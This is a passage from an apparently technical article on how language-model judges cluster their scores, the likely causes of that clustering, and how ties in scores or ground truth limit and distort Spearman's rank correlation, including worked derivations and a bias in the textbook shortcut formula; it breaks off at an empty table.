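The main measures in these three experiments were average moves, shares of changed scores and absolute ICCs, which all respond to the size of the scores. Rank correlation (ρ), which measures how well the models put items in order, changes only if two items swap places or a tie appears or disappears.

In an invented example, a model gives five comments normalized scores of 0.10, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90, which rank them in the same order as the human labels. A new scale then changes the scores in one of three ways. The ICC in the table measures absolute agreement between the new scores and the old ones.

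| Effect of the new scale | New scores | Average move | Moved more than 0.10 | ICC | ρ with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezes all scores into the upper half | 0.55, 0.725, 0.75, 0.775, 0.95 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.51 | 1 |
| Reverses the middle three | 0.10, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.04 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Rounds to three points | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.06 | 0% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Squeezing the scores leaves ρ at 1 but makes every other measure look much worse. Reversing the three middle comments lowers ρ to 0.60, though the other measures barely change. We therefore can't work out the loss of ρ from an average score change of 0.10, and an ICC of 0.853 on one scale and 0.805 on another doesn't show that the first scale ranks items better.

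Li and colleagues found the same gap between correlation and agreement in real data. When people and models scored summaries of news articles, the correlation between their scores was fairly high, but the ICC was between 0.46 and 0.58, depending on the scale. The judge that gave most answers a 7.0 on the range from 6.2 to 7.2 may also have ranked them nearly as well as before. If it gave a 7.0 to exactly the answers that had earned a 5 out of 5, and kept the others in order below them, the ranking would be identical even though every top answer would lose 20 points out of 100.

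Which measure matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about people rating photographs. If one rater gives higher marks than another, it matters little to researchers who want the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but a lot to those who want all faces above a fixed score. A website that removes every comment with a toxicity score above 0.67 would remove far more comments on a signed scale, even if the model ranked them in the same order on both scales.

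### How much does ρ itself change?

The best direct evidence is in an appendix to *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, which compares the scores with human labels. Across all five models, both prompts and all 16 scales, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.95 for sentiment and between 0.24 and 0.38 for toxicity. These ranges include differences between models as well as between scales, so for any one model, changing the scale could have changed ρ by at most 0.08 for sentiment and 0.14 for toxicity.

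For sentiment this is a narrow range. The lowest values, 0.87 to 0.90, came from the scales that allowed only three whole numbers. On such a scale 5,000 reviews share three scores, so the scores cannot reflect most of the differences between the reviews. The number of different scores a model can give therefore seems to matter more for ρ than where the scale begins and ends. A model may use far fewer scores than the scale allows, because models give some values more often than others.

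The toxicity result is harder to interpret. A change of up to 0.14 is large next to a ρ of 0.24, but the published range doesn't show how much of it comes from the scale. The low values may be partly due to the labels, which record how many people found a comment toxic, not how toxic they found it. Still, ρ did not collapse even though up to 40% of the comments changed category, which means many of them must have moved together.

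For political leaning, the only labels were left, centre and right, so Jo and colleagues used macro-F1 instead of ρ. Macro-F1 measures how well the model sorts texts into each category, averaged over the categories. For the same model and prompt, it differed by 0.09 to 0.23 between the best and worst scales. Macro-F1 depends on fixed boundaries between the categories, so shifting every score by the same amount can lower it without changing ρ. These differences are therefore a poor guide to how much ρ would have changed.

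Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the answers of eight models, including itself, to the mathematics problems and to Arena-Hard on six score ranges. The average score on Arena-Hard fell by 9.8 points on the range from 0.74 to 1.48, but the eight models stayed in the same order on every range. This is reassuring for comparing whole models, but ranking models is much easier than ranking single items, because each average covers 500 answers and most of the models were several points apart.

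A scale can reorder individual items if it changes g for some of them and not for others. Suppose that on a signed scale a model gives harmless comments about sport a −5 and harmless comments about politics a 0. A mildly rude comment about sport, at −2, would then rank below a harmless one about politics. An unsigned scale would avoid this if the model gave both kinds of harmless comment a 0.

The geography studies of 2024 and 2026 used only the scale from 0.0 to 9.9, so we do not know how much their values of ρ depend on it. The evidence from texts suggests that replacing it with 0 to 100 would change the average scores more than the rankings. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their main analysis on at least one other scale. For a study that reports ρ, this means scoring the same places on each scale and computing ρ with the ground truth each time. It is also worth computing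 the correlation between the sets of scores, because two rankings can match the ground truth equally well but get different places wrong.

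## Why do models give the same few scores?

When scoring items from 0 to 100, a model typically uses only a few dozen of the 101 whole numbers and gives most items one of a handful of scores. Early chat models already did this. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100. Most of their 64,000 ratings fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. In *CBEval* (2024), a model marked 1,000 student essays out of 100 and gave multiples of five disproportionately often, especially 65.

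### How to measure clustering

A histogram shows how many items got each score and where on the scale the scores cluster. Researchers also want a single number for comparing models or scales, but counting the different scores a model gives overstates how finely it distinguishes items.

Suppose a model rates 100 places from 0.0 to 9.9. It gives 8.5 to 40 places, 7.5 to 30 and 6.5 to 20, and gives each of the other ten places a score of its own. That makes 13 different scores, but ten of them set only a single place apart from the rest. The tie probability, the chance that two places drawn at random have the same score, takes account of this. It is the sum of the squared shares:

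0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.291

(The formula allows the same place to be picked twice, which makes almost no difference with thousands of items.) The effective number of levels is 1/0.291, or 3.4, so the model's 13 scores produce as many ties as 3.4 equally used scores would.

The number of different scores also grows with the number of items, because rare scores turn up only in large samples. The effective number of levels barely changes with sample size.

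### What a scale from 0 to 100 is worth

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured clustering in judges that select training data for other models. They took 15,406 responses to 4,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models. Three judges evaluated every response in five formats:

- accept or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
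- a score from 0 to 100
- a comparison with one fixed answer to the same instruction
- a tournament between all the answers to an instruction

The judges used greedy decoding and did not reason before answering. On the 0 to 100 scale, they gave these results, with the 1 to 5 scale for comparison:

| Judge | Different scores | Share on multiples of five | Tie probability | Effective levels | Effective levels on 1 to 5 |
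|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 99.6% | 0.143 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33 | 95.9% | 0.101 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 33 | 74.7% | 0.121 | 8.2 | 3.8 |

The longer scale has about twenty times as many values as the shorter one, but the effective number of levels was only 1.7 to 3 times as high. DeepSeek's count of 37 different scores gives equal weight to one it used 3,791 times and one it used only twice. Four scores, 85, 75, 45 and 65, made up 70.2% of its responses. When Gondara and colleagues drew random thirds of the responses, DeepSeek's count fell from 37 to 28 on average, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

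A preference for multiples of five only partly explains why models give the same few scores. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a judge that used them all equally often would have 21 effective levels, not 7 or 10. Nemotron gave scores that weren't multiples of five far more often than Qwen did, but had fewer effective levels.

The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability across the 15 combinations of format and judge, and the judge accounted for 0.4%. Some of the format's effect is arithmetic, since a judge that can only accept or reject must give the same score to both items in at least about half of all pairs. Rank coefficients treat ties differently, so the choice of coefficient can change which format looks best.

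Some tied scores are correct. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 answers from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of them a 5.0. Many of those answers were correct solutions to mathematics or science problems, which deserve the same score. People's ratings cluster too. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), 49% of nearly 10,000 baseball fans rated their day at the game a 9 or a 10. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses "scoring bias" only for a tendency to give certain scores whatever the input. This bias and real similarity between the items can produce the same histogram, so it helps to see how other models or people score the same items.

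### Different models cluster in different places

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. Five open models from the Llama and Qwen families rated 334 survey answers about immigration for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements for negativity, and 3,499 statements from hearings in the US House of Representatives for grandstanding, all on a scale from 1 to 9.

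Crowdworkers compared the texts in pairs, and Licht and colleagues turned their choices into human reference scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This statistical model gives each text a strength, and stronger texts are more likely to win a comparison. The human scores for fear of immigration had two peaks, symmetric around the middle of the scale. No language model reproduced this shape. Both Llama models' scores had two peaks but weren't symmetric, and the Qwen models' scores were lopsided. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

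The comparison with people is limited because Bradley-Terry scores can take any value, so they would rarely tie even if the same crowdworkers would have clustered their ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. The disagreement between the models is stronger evidence that the clusters don't only reflect similar texts. The models all rated the same texts on the same scale, so if similarity were the only cause, their clusters should have been in much the same places. But their agreement was moderate at best, even within a model family.

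Other comparisons show similar differences between models. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models scored attempts at research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while the Qwen3 models, especially the largest, gave mostly scores near 10. The prompt also affects which scores a model gives. In *PRAIB* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, 58.6% of DeepSeek's ratings under one prompt were 8, and adding reviewing guidelines moved Gemma's ratings from mostly 6 and 7 to mostly 7 and 8.

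Researchers have tested how two proposed causes, greedy decoding and scoring items one at a time, affect actual ratings. The evidence about a third, training, is mostly indirect, and the idea that models cluster their scores out of caution is still a conjecture.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding creates ties because it reports only the most probable score. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to three possible scores for two places:

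| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Greedy score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Place B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.2 |

Both places get an 8, although the expected scores, the averages weighted by probability, put B ahead of A.

Licht and colleagues compared greedy and expected scores. On the survey answers about immigration, the greedy scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally concentrated on 6. Averaging smoothed the smaller model's scores considerably, but did less for the larger model, which put much more probability on its top choice. On the campaign advertisements, Llama 3.3 70B's expected scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.

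Greedy decoding can explain much of the clustering when a model spreads its probability over several scores, but little of it when the model is nearly certain of one. In that case, the clustering must come from the probabilities themselves, and so from something the model learned in training. Averaging is only a partial remedy for this reason. Gondara and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, and they caution that their figures describe the formats in combination with it.

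### Round numbers in training text

People write round numbers more often than other numbers. In Dolma, an open collection of training text, Licht and colleagues found roughly 5 million occurrences of "25 percent", compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". A model trained to predict such text should learn to assign a higher probability to 25 than to 24 or 26.

The probabilities that models assign to scores fit this explanation. *Rescaling confidence* examined them for two large open models that rated their confidence in their own answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 4 Maverick put 92.4% of the probability of its top candidates on multiples of five, and Qwen3 235B put 94.1%. On a scale from 0 to 20, the shares fell to 67.3% and 69.8%. Multiples of five make up a similar fraction of both scales (21 of 101 values and 5 of 21), so their frequency does not explain the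 drop. Models may favor multiples of five most when scores look like percentages, which people often round.

Models also favor round numbers when they aren't using a rating scale. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products. The prompt required only that the percentages add up to 100. Depending on the model, between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if all whole numbers were equally likely. Human advisers may well round in the same way, so the rounding doesn't necessarily make the advice bad.

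When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web for interest rates and market news first, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100% to 96% for the older GPT-4o. The preference therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. Exact figures in the search results may have made exact figures more likely in the answer, though the experiment did not test this.

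Most evidence that number frequencies in training text affect a model's output comes from arithmetic. Under Benford's law, the first digit of many real-world figures is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew towards small digits in a 22-terabyte training collection. They gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. Disabling a small set of neurons reduced the skew and corrected some answers.

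This shows which parts of the model produce the skew, but proving that the training text caused it would require training a model on text with different number frequencies. The arithmetic finding also doesn't explain ratings well. A preference for small digits would produce many scores in the teens and twenties, but DeepSeek's most common scores were 85 and 75. If training text is the cause, the skew in ratings probably comes from how people write marks and percentages rather than from how often each digit occurs.

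Some clusters do not fit the round-number explanation. Llama prefers 1 and 8, though neither is rounder than its neighbours. When Kim and colleagues used a range from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, which GPT-5-mini gave in 32.9% of cases, rather than the rounder 4.0 or 4.5. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism behind their results remains unclear.

### Instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. This second stage, instruction tuning, makes models much more predictable when they choose numbers.

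Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, all with at most 8 billion parameters. Ansari prompted each model for a random whole number from 1 to some limit and calculated the probability of every number in the range instead of collecting answers. Ansari then measured the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely.

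For numbers from 1 to 30, this share rose after tuning in all 15 pairs. In Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a possible 0.967, and the tuned model gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The smallest rise was in SmolLM2 1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. The most likely number varied between models and was hard to predict from the base version. In Qwen3 1.7B, it was 17 before tuning and 15 afterwards.

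*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides evidence that tuning helps cause the distortion in models' random draws. The experiment started with a base model and added the weight changes from tuning in steps. The model's random draws became more distorted at each step.

But the tuned models in these tests avoid the round numbers that tuned models favour in ratings. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of ten 0.92 times the probability they would have in a uniform draw, while tuned models gave them almost none. Yet GPT-4, a tuned model, often gave ratings such as 70 and 80.

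The request must also affect which numbers models favour, because if they only repeated the most common numbers in their training text, they would favour round numbers both when rating and when picking a random number. A plausible explanation is that a round number suits a rating because it signals a rough judgement, whereas a random number is supposed to look arbitrary. Tuning may then strengthen whichever answer seems typical for the request. Ansari suggests that the tuning data may contain people's habits in choosing numbers, but could not check because the developers have not published it. The psychological account of human number choice that Ansari used for comparison does not include a tendency to avoid round numbers.

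Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a single neuron in Qwen3 4B with a large effect on its choice of number. Switching it off raised the share of 17s among the model's answers for the range from 1 to 40 from 2% to 77%, on wordings they had not used to find the neuron. A number preference can therefore depend heavily on a tiny part of a model, but Huang and Liu leave open how training creates it.

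In all these tests of tuning, models picked numbers freely, and no answer was better than another. A rating depends on the item, so a tuned model might put just as much of its probability on one score for each item and still spread its scores widely across different items. To test whether tuning causes clustered ratings, a researcher could have the base and tuned versions of a model rate the same items and compare their effective numbers of levels. The base version would probably need a few worked examples in the prompt to answer in the right format.

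### Scoring one item at a time

A model that sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, so it may give every decent answer an 85. Direct comparisons reveal differences that scores hide. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When asked which of two answers was better, it almost always picked one, even though the prompt allowed a tie.

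That experiment changed two things, because the model saw a second answer and also no longer had to produce a score. A cleaner test of whether seeing other answers helps is to show a model several answers together and still ask for a score on each. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judges scored answers to medical and science questions either singly or in batches. Ties were more common with batches in seven of eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model, and almost unchanged in the eighth. In one case with the smaller judge, Qwen2.5 3B, the share of ties rose from 26.3% to 63.6%. The answers came from models in training, so the two methods may not have scored exactly the same answers, but the results give no sign that batches reduce ties.

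Other items in the prompt do influence the judge. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers, but accuracy against human labels stayed close to that of judging items one at a time.

For judges of this size, then, scoring items separately is at most part of the cause. Asking for a number may matter more than the absence of other items to compare. Larger models might use the other items in a batch to spread their scores, but these batch experiments only tested models with up to 32 billion parameters.

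### Caution on sensitive topics

Manvi and colleagues suspected that models are cautious on sensitive topics. Such caution could add to the clustering of scores on those topics, but it cannot be the general cause, because scores also cluster in essay marks, judgements of mathematics and investment percentages. Testing whether caution contributes would require a comparison with a harmless but equally vague topic, such as how pleasant a place's scenery is, because a model with little to go on might also give every place a similar score.

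## What does Spearman's coefficient compute, and what do ties do to it?

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of numbers x and y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two means. The numerator is large when items above the mean on one measure are also above it on the other, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. For ρ, x and y are the ranks of the scores and of the true values, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest. Tied items each get the average of the ranks they fill, called their mid-rank, so three tied places that fill ranks 8, 9 and 10 each have a mid-rank of 9.

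The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed correlating ranks in 1904, in "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things". He was still a graduate student, according to the Personality Project, a psychology website, and the paper built on Francis Galton's work on correlation. Spearman's own formula differed slightly from the modern one, according to StatsRef's *rank correlation*. The treatment of ties took longer to settle. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, trace it to Karl Pearson, who suggested several ways of ranking tied items, and to the statistician known as "Student". Student worked out how ties affect ρ by treating ρ as a Pearson correlation between two rankings, which is how software computes it today.

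### Why use ranks?

Suppose five places have 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre, and a model scores them 1.0, 3.0, 5.0, 7.0 and 9.0. The scores rank the places correctly, so Spearman's ρ is 1, but Pearson's r is only 0.76 because the scores rise in equal steps while the densities rise tenfold each time. A second model scores the same places 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 9.9. Its r is 0.997, although it barely separates the four least dense places.

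The first model's r is below 1 because its g, the rule that turns an estimate into a score, happens to follow the logarithm of density, not because the model is worse at geography. If the researcher had taken logarithms first, r would be 1. But the researcher can't know the right transformation, which may differ between models and topics, and ρ can be computed without one.

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) preferred ρ for a different reason, which is that Pearson's coefficient assumes normally distributed data. That assumption matters for the usual significance tests, but r describes a linear relationship in data of any shape. For scores on an invented scale, the better reason to use ranks is that g is unknown.

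### A perfect order with ties

Ties lower ρ even when the model gets nothing wrong. Take ten places in true order, from the least to the most dense, and suppose a model scores them 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 8. It never scores a sparser place above a denser one. The mean rank is 5.5, and the mid-ranks are as follows:

| True ranks | Score | Mid-rank | Mid-rank minus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −4 |
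| 3 to 7 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 8 to 10 | 8 | 9 | 3.5 |

The squared differences in the last column, counted once for each place, add up to 2 × 16 + 5 × 0.25 + 3 × 12.25 = 70. For the true ranks, which run from 1 to 10 without ties, the same sum is 82.5. The top of the fraction also comes to 70, because each group's mid-rank is the average of its true ranks. So

ρ = 70 / √(82.5 × 70) = √(70 / 82.5) = 0.92.

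The missing 0.08 reflects the 14 pairs of places, out of 45, that the model left undecided.

### The ceiling

The same steps give the highest ρ that any set of tied scores can reach when the ground truth has no ties. The squared differences of the ranks 1 to n from their mean add up to (n³ − n)/12. A group of t tied items would, if untied, fill t consecutive ranks, whose squared differences from the group's own mean add up to (t³ − t)/12. Giving every item in the group the mid-rank removes exactly this amount. The fraction that all the groups together remove is

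T = Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n),

where the sum runs over the groups of tied items. T is 0 if there are no ties and 1 if every item has the same score. If the groups are in the right order, the top of the fraction in ρ equals the sum of squares that is left, as it did with the ten places, and so

highest possible ρ = √(1 − T).

No other arrangement of the same scores can give a higher coefficient, because the numerator is largest when the items with the highest true ranks get the highest mid-ranks. For the ten places, T is (6 + 120 + 24)/990 = 0.15, which again gives 0.92.

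With many items, T is approximately the sum of the cubes of the fractions of items given each score. For example, if half the items get one score and half get another, T = 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25. The table lists the ceiling and the effective number of levels for several score distributions.

| Spread of the scores | Effective levels | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 2 | 0.87 |
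| Five equal groups | 5 | 0.98 |
| Ten equal groups | 10 | 0.995 |
| 90% on one score, the top 10% on another | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 90% on one score, the top 10% all different | 1.2 | 0.52 |

A coarse scale therefore lowers the maximum ρ very little if the model uses all of it. Five equally used scores allow a ρ of 0.98, and moving to ten adds only 0.015. Uneven use lowers the maximum far more. A judge that can only accept or reject, and accepts half the items, can reach 0.87, while a judge with a hundred scores that gives 90% of items the same one cannot exceed 0.52. Perfect distinctions among the remaining 10% raise the maximum by only 0.001, as the last row shows.

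This happens because T cubes each cluster's share of the items. A cluster with half of the items contributes 0.125 to T, and one with 90% contributes 0.729. If all the other items have different scores, a single cluster lowers the ceiling to 0.94 when it holds 50% of the items, 0.81 at 70%, 0.70 at 80%, 0.52 at 90% and 0.17 at 99%. The ceiling is the same whether the cluster is at the bottom, middle or top of the scale.

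The tie probability sums squared shares, while the ceiling depends on cubed shares, so the tie probability gives only an estimate of the ceiling, though a fairly good one when clustering is moderate. For example, the model whose 13 different scores amounted to 3.4 effective levels has a ceiling of 0.95, close to the 0.96 that 3.4 equal groups would have if such a grouping were possible.

### How should ties count against the model?

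Dividing ρ by its ceiling turns a ρ of 0.42 under a ceiling of 0.52 into 0.81. The result measures how well the model ordered the groups it made. It leaves out the model's failure to distinguish most of the items from one another, which is a large part of what the researcher wanted to know.

A later statistician, Woodbury, treated ties more strictly than ρ does. Urbano and Marrero describe the method, which compares an observer's ranking with a true one that has no ties. It averages the coefficient over every possible way of breaking the observer's ties, which for ρ gives ρ√(1 − T). The ten places get 0.85 instead of 0.92, and a model that ties everything gets 0. Kendall later built both treatments into his own coefficient, following Woodbury for τ-a and Student for τ-b.

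Using mid-ranks is easy to confuse with breaking ties at random, because a mid-rank is the average of an item's ranks over all ways of breaking the tie. But averaging the ranks before computing ρ reduces the variation in the denominator, which makes up for part of the loss in the numerator. ρ on mid-ranks is therefore a fairly lenient measure of accuracy.

### When ρ depends on one item

Heavy clustering makes ρ unstable as well as low. Suppose a model gives nine of ten places a 7.0 and the other an 8.0. The nine share a mid-rank of 5 and the other place has rank 10, so T is 720/990 = 0.73. If the place with the 8.0 is truly the densest, ρ reaches its ceiling of 0.52. If it is the second densest, ρ is 0.41, and each further step down the true ranking lowers ρ by another 0.12, to a minimum of −0.52.

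If the two densest places swap scores in an untied ranking of ten, ρ falls from 1 to 0.99. In the example with three groups, swapping the scores of two neighbouring places lowers ρ from 0.92 to 0.87 at worst. When one place has a different score and the rest are tied, the same mistake can lower ρ by about 0.12.

A ρ of 0.52 is also easy to get by luck here. A model that picked one place at random would have a one in ten chance of picking the densest, for a ρ of 0.52, and the same chance of picking the sparsest, for a ρ of −0.52. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 0.20, while the usual approximation gives 0.12. The manual for *spearmanr*, a function in the widely used Python library SciPy, warns that its p-values are accurate only for samples of more than about 500. For smaller samples it suggests a permutation test, which shuffles the pairings between scores and true values and counts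 how often a coefficient as large results.

With more items, ρ depends on which group of places gets the higher score, rather than on a single place. If a model scores 200 of 2,000 places higher than the rest, ρ is 0.52 when they are the 200 densest, 0.40 when they are the next 200, and about 0.29 when they are picked at random from the denser half. Any information the model has about the other 1,800 places doesn't affect these values, because it gave them all the same score.

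### Ties in the ground truth

True values can tie too. Among the six topics with ground truth in the 2024 geography study, night-time light is the obvious example, because a satellite may record no light over thinly settled land. The number of places that tie at zero depends partly on the size of the area averaged around each point, since an average over 625 pixels is zero only if every pixel is zero.

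The formula treats scores and true values alike, so ties in the truth alone impose the same ceiling, √(1 − T). When both sides have ties, the highest possible ρ also depends on whether the same items tie. Suppose half of a large sample is dark. Each of the four models below scores every lit place above every dark one, and none of them puts any pair in the wrong order:

| Scores for dark places | Scores for lit places | ρ |
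|---|---|---|
| All 0.0 | All different, in the right order | 1 |
| All different | All different, in the right order | 0.94 |
| All 0.0 | All 9.0 | 0.93 |
| All different | All 9.0 | 0.86 |

A model that gives every dark place a 0.0 correctly produces a large group of tied scores. If it gives them scores from 0.1 to 2.0 instead, ρ falls because those places are tied in the ground truth.

Whether that loss is fair depends on why the true values tie. Urbano and Marrero quote Kendall's observation that a tie can mean that the objects really are indistinguishable or that the observer can't tell them apart. Two patches of empty desert may be equally dark. A hamlet with a few lamps is brighter than the desert, but a satellite could fail to detect the lamps and record the two as equal. A model that scored the hamlet slightly higher would then get a lower ρ even though it ranked the two correctly.

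Statisticians have studied this problem for "zero-inflated" data, in which many values are exactly zero. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) notes that with discrete data the attainable range of ρ is generally narrower than −1 to 1 and depends on how each variable is distributed. The coefficient may therefore mislead readers who don't know its bounds. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) derives the upper bound from the share of zeros in each variable. These bounds apply to a form of ρ that, like Woodbury's, doesn't adjust for ties, so it stays below 1 even when the zeros match perfectly. With mid-ranks, ρ can reach 1 when the zeros match, as in the first row of the table.

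### The textbook shortcut

Many textbooks and papers define ρ by a different formula:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is convenient by hand, because it needs no means or square roots. Without ties it gives exactly the same result as Pearson's formula on the ranks. With ties it doesn't, and the error can be large.

To find the error when only the scores have ties, write A for (n³ − n)/12, the sum of squares of the untied ranks. The sum for the mid-ranks is A(1 − T), and by the definition of ρ, the sum of products at the top of the fraction is ρA√(1 − T). Both sets of ranks have the same mean, so

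Σd² = A + A(1 − T) − 2ρA√(1 − T).

The bottom of the shortcut, n(n² − 1), is 12A. Substituting both gives

shortcut = 1 − Σd²/(2A) = ρ√(1 − T) + T/2.

The first term is the average coefficient over all ways of breaking the ties, as in Woodbury's approach. The second term, T/2, doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are. Tied items all get a rank near the middle of their group, so none of them can be very far from its true rank, and Σd² stays small. If the ground truth has no ties, any tie in the scores makes the shortcut higher than the correct ρ.

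Here are the results for ten places:

| Scores | T | ρ | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different, in the right order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups of 2, 5 and 3, in the right order | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Nine tied, the densest place higher | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Nine tied, the second densest higher | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Nine tied, the sparsest place higher | 0.73 | −0.52 | 0.09 |
| All tied | 1 | undefined | 0.50 |

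With moderate ties the shortcut's error is tiny, 0.003 in the second row, so a researcher who checked it on such an example might conclude that it is safe. With heavy clustering, the shortcut can turn a strongly negative correlation into a slightly positive one. A model that gives every place the same score gets 0.50, which many readers would take for moderate knowledge. If a model gave one score to 90% of a large sample and another to the remaining 10%, chosen at random, the shortcut would average about 0.37, although the correct ρ would be near zero.

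Papers on clustered scores print this formula. Kumar and colleagues gave six models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each chosen answer with the model's stated certainty. Certainty was stated as one of six phrases, from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which the researchers converted into 1.0, 0.8 and so on down to 0. The spacing of these numbers doesn't affect ρ, but with only six values, many ties are inevitable. GPT-4 did best, with an average ρ of 0.42. This is far below the maximum of 0.99 that would be possible if it had used all six phrases equally often, but not far below the maximum of 0.52 that would be possible if it had used "very certain" nine times out of ten and "fairly certain" otherwise.

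Varshney, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaEmpact*, print the shortcut as well. They trained small models to label sentences from news reports about extreme weather. For each sentence a model divides a probability of 1 among several categories, and ρ compares its ranking of the categories with human annotations. In such a task both sides can have ties, since any categories that get no probability tie at zero. The shortcut then becomes

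ρ√((1 − T₁)(1 − T₂)) + (T₁ + T₂)/2,

with one T for each side. Suppose, in an invented case, that there are eight categories, that the annotator puts everything on one and that the model puts everything on a different one. The model's answer is completely wrong, and ρ is −0.14. The shortcut gives 0.62.

The formula a paper prints doesn't show how its results were calculated. Common software applies Pearson's formula to mid-ranks, so researchers who used it got the correct value whichever formula they printed. SciPy's function does this. In an example in its manual, it correlates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 5, 6, 7, 8, 7 and returns 0.821, the mid-rank value, where the shortcut would give 0.825. The results in *Confidence Under the Hood* also look more like those of the correct formula. GPT-3's coefficients were between −0.04 and 0.01 on all five sets of questions, and if its stated certainty was heavily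 clustered, the shortcut would probably have put them well above zero. The printed formula is mainly a risk for readers who program it themselves or ask an AI model to do it.

### When every score is the same

If a model gives every item the same score, all the mid-ranks equal the mean rank. The numerator and denominator of ρ are then both zero, so the coefficient is undefined. SciPy issues a warning and returns "nan" (not a number). The same happens if all the true values are equal.

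This could well happen in studies that compute ρ for many small sets of items, such as five answers to each of 100 questions. Suppose a judge gives all five answers the same score on 60 of the questions, so ρ is undefined for those questions, and ρ averages 0.60 on the other 40. Software that skips undefined values reports an average of 0.60, while counting each of them as 0 gives 0.24. If the answers differed in quality, 0 is a sensible value. Urbano and Marrero reason the same way for τ-a, since an observer who ties everything is no better than chance at ranking. If the answers were equally good, the judge was right to tie them, and the question can't test its ranking. A researcher should at least report how many coefficients were undefined and how they were handled.

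An undefined ρ can also make measures calculated from it undefined. To measure bias on sensitive topics, Manvi and colleagues multiply ρ by the average distance of the scores from their mean, among other things. They regard a model that gives every place the same score as unbiased. That average distance is 0 for such a model, so its bias should be 0 too, but ρ is "nan" and zero times "nan" is "nan", so a program has to handle this case separately.

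ρ is defined as long as one score differs from the rest, but if only one does, ρ can be at most √(3/(n + 1)) for n items. That maximum is 0.52 for ten places but only 0.04 for 2,000. A model that gave 1,999 places a 7.0 and correctly gave the densest one an 8.0 would have a ρ of 0.04, close to what a model would get by scoring places at random.

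## When do clustered scores make the correlation misleading?

If a model's scores are heavily tied and ρ is low, the model may lack information about how the places compare, or it may have more information than its scores show. Manvi and colleagues scored the same 2,000 places with each of two models, using both greedy scores and expected scores. Expected scores almost never tie, so comparing the two kinds of score helps to tell these cases apart.

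### Ties can hide an order that the model has

The table gives ρ for both kinds of score. "Spread" is the average distance of the greedy scores from their mean, in points on the 0.0 to 9.9 scale.

| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo: spread | Greedy ρ | Expected ρ | GPT-4 Turbo: spread | Greedy ρ | Expected ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
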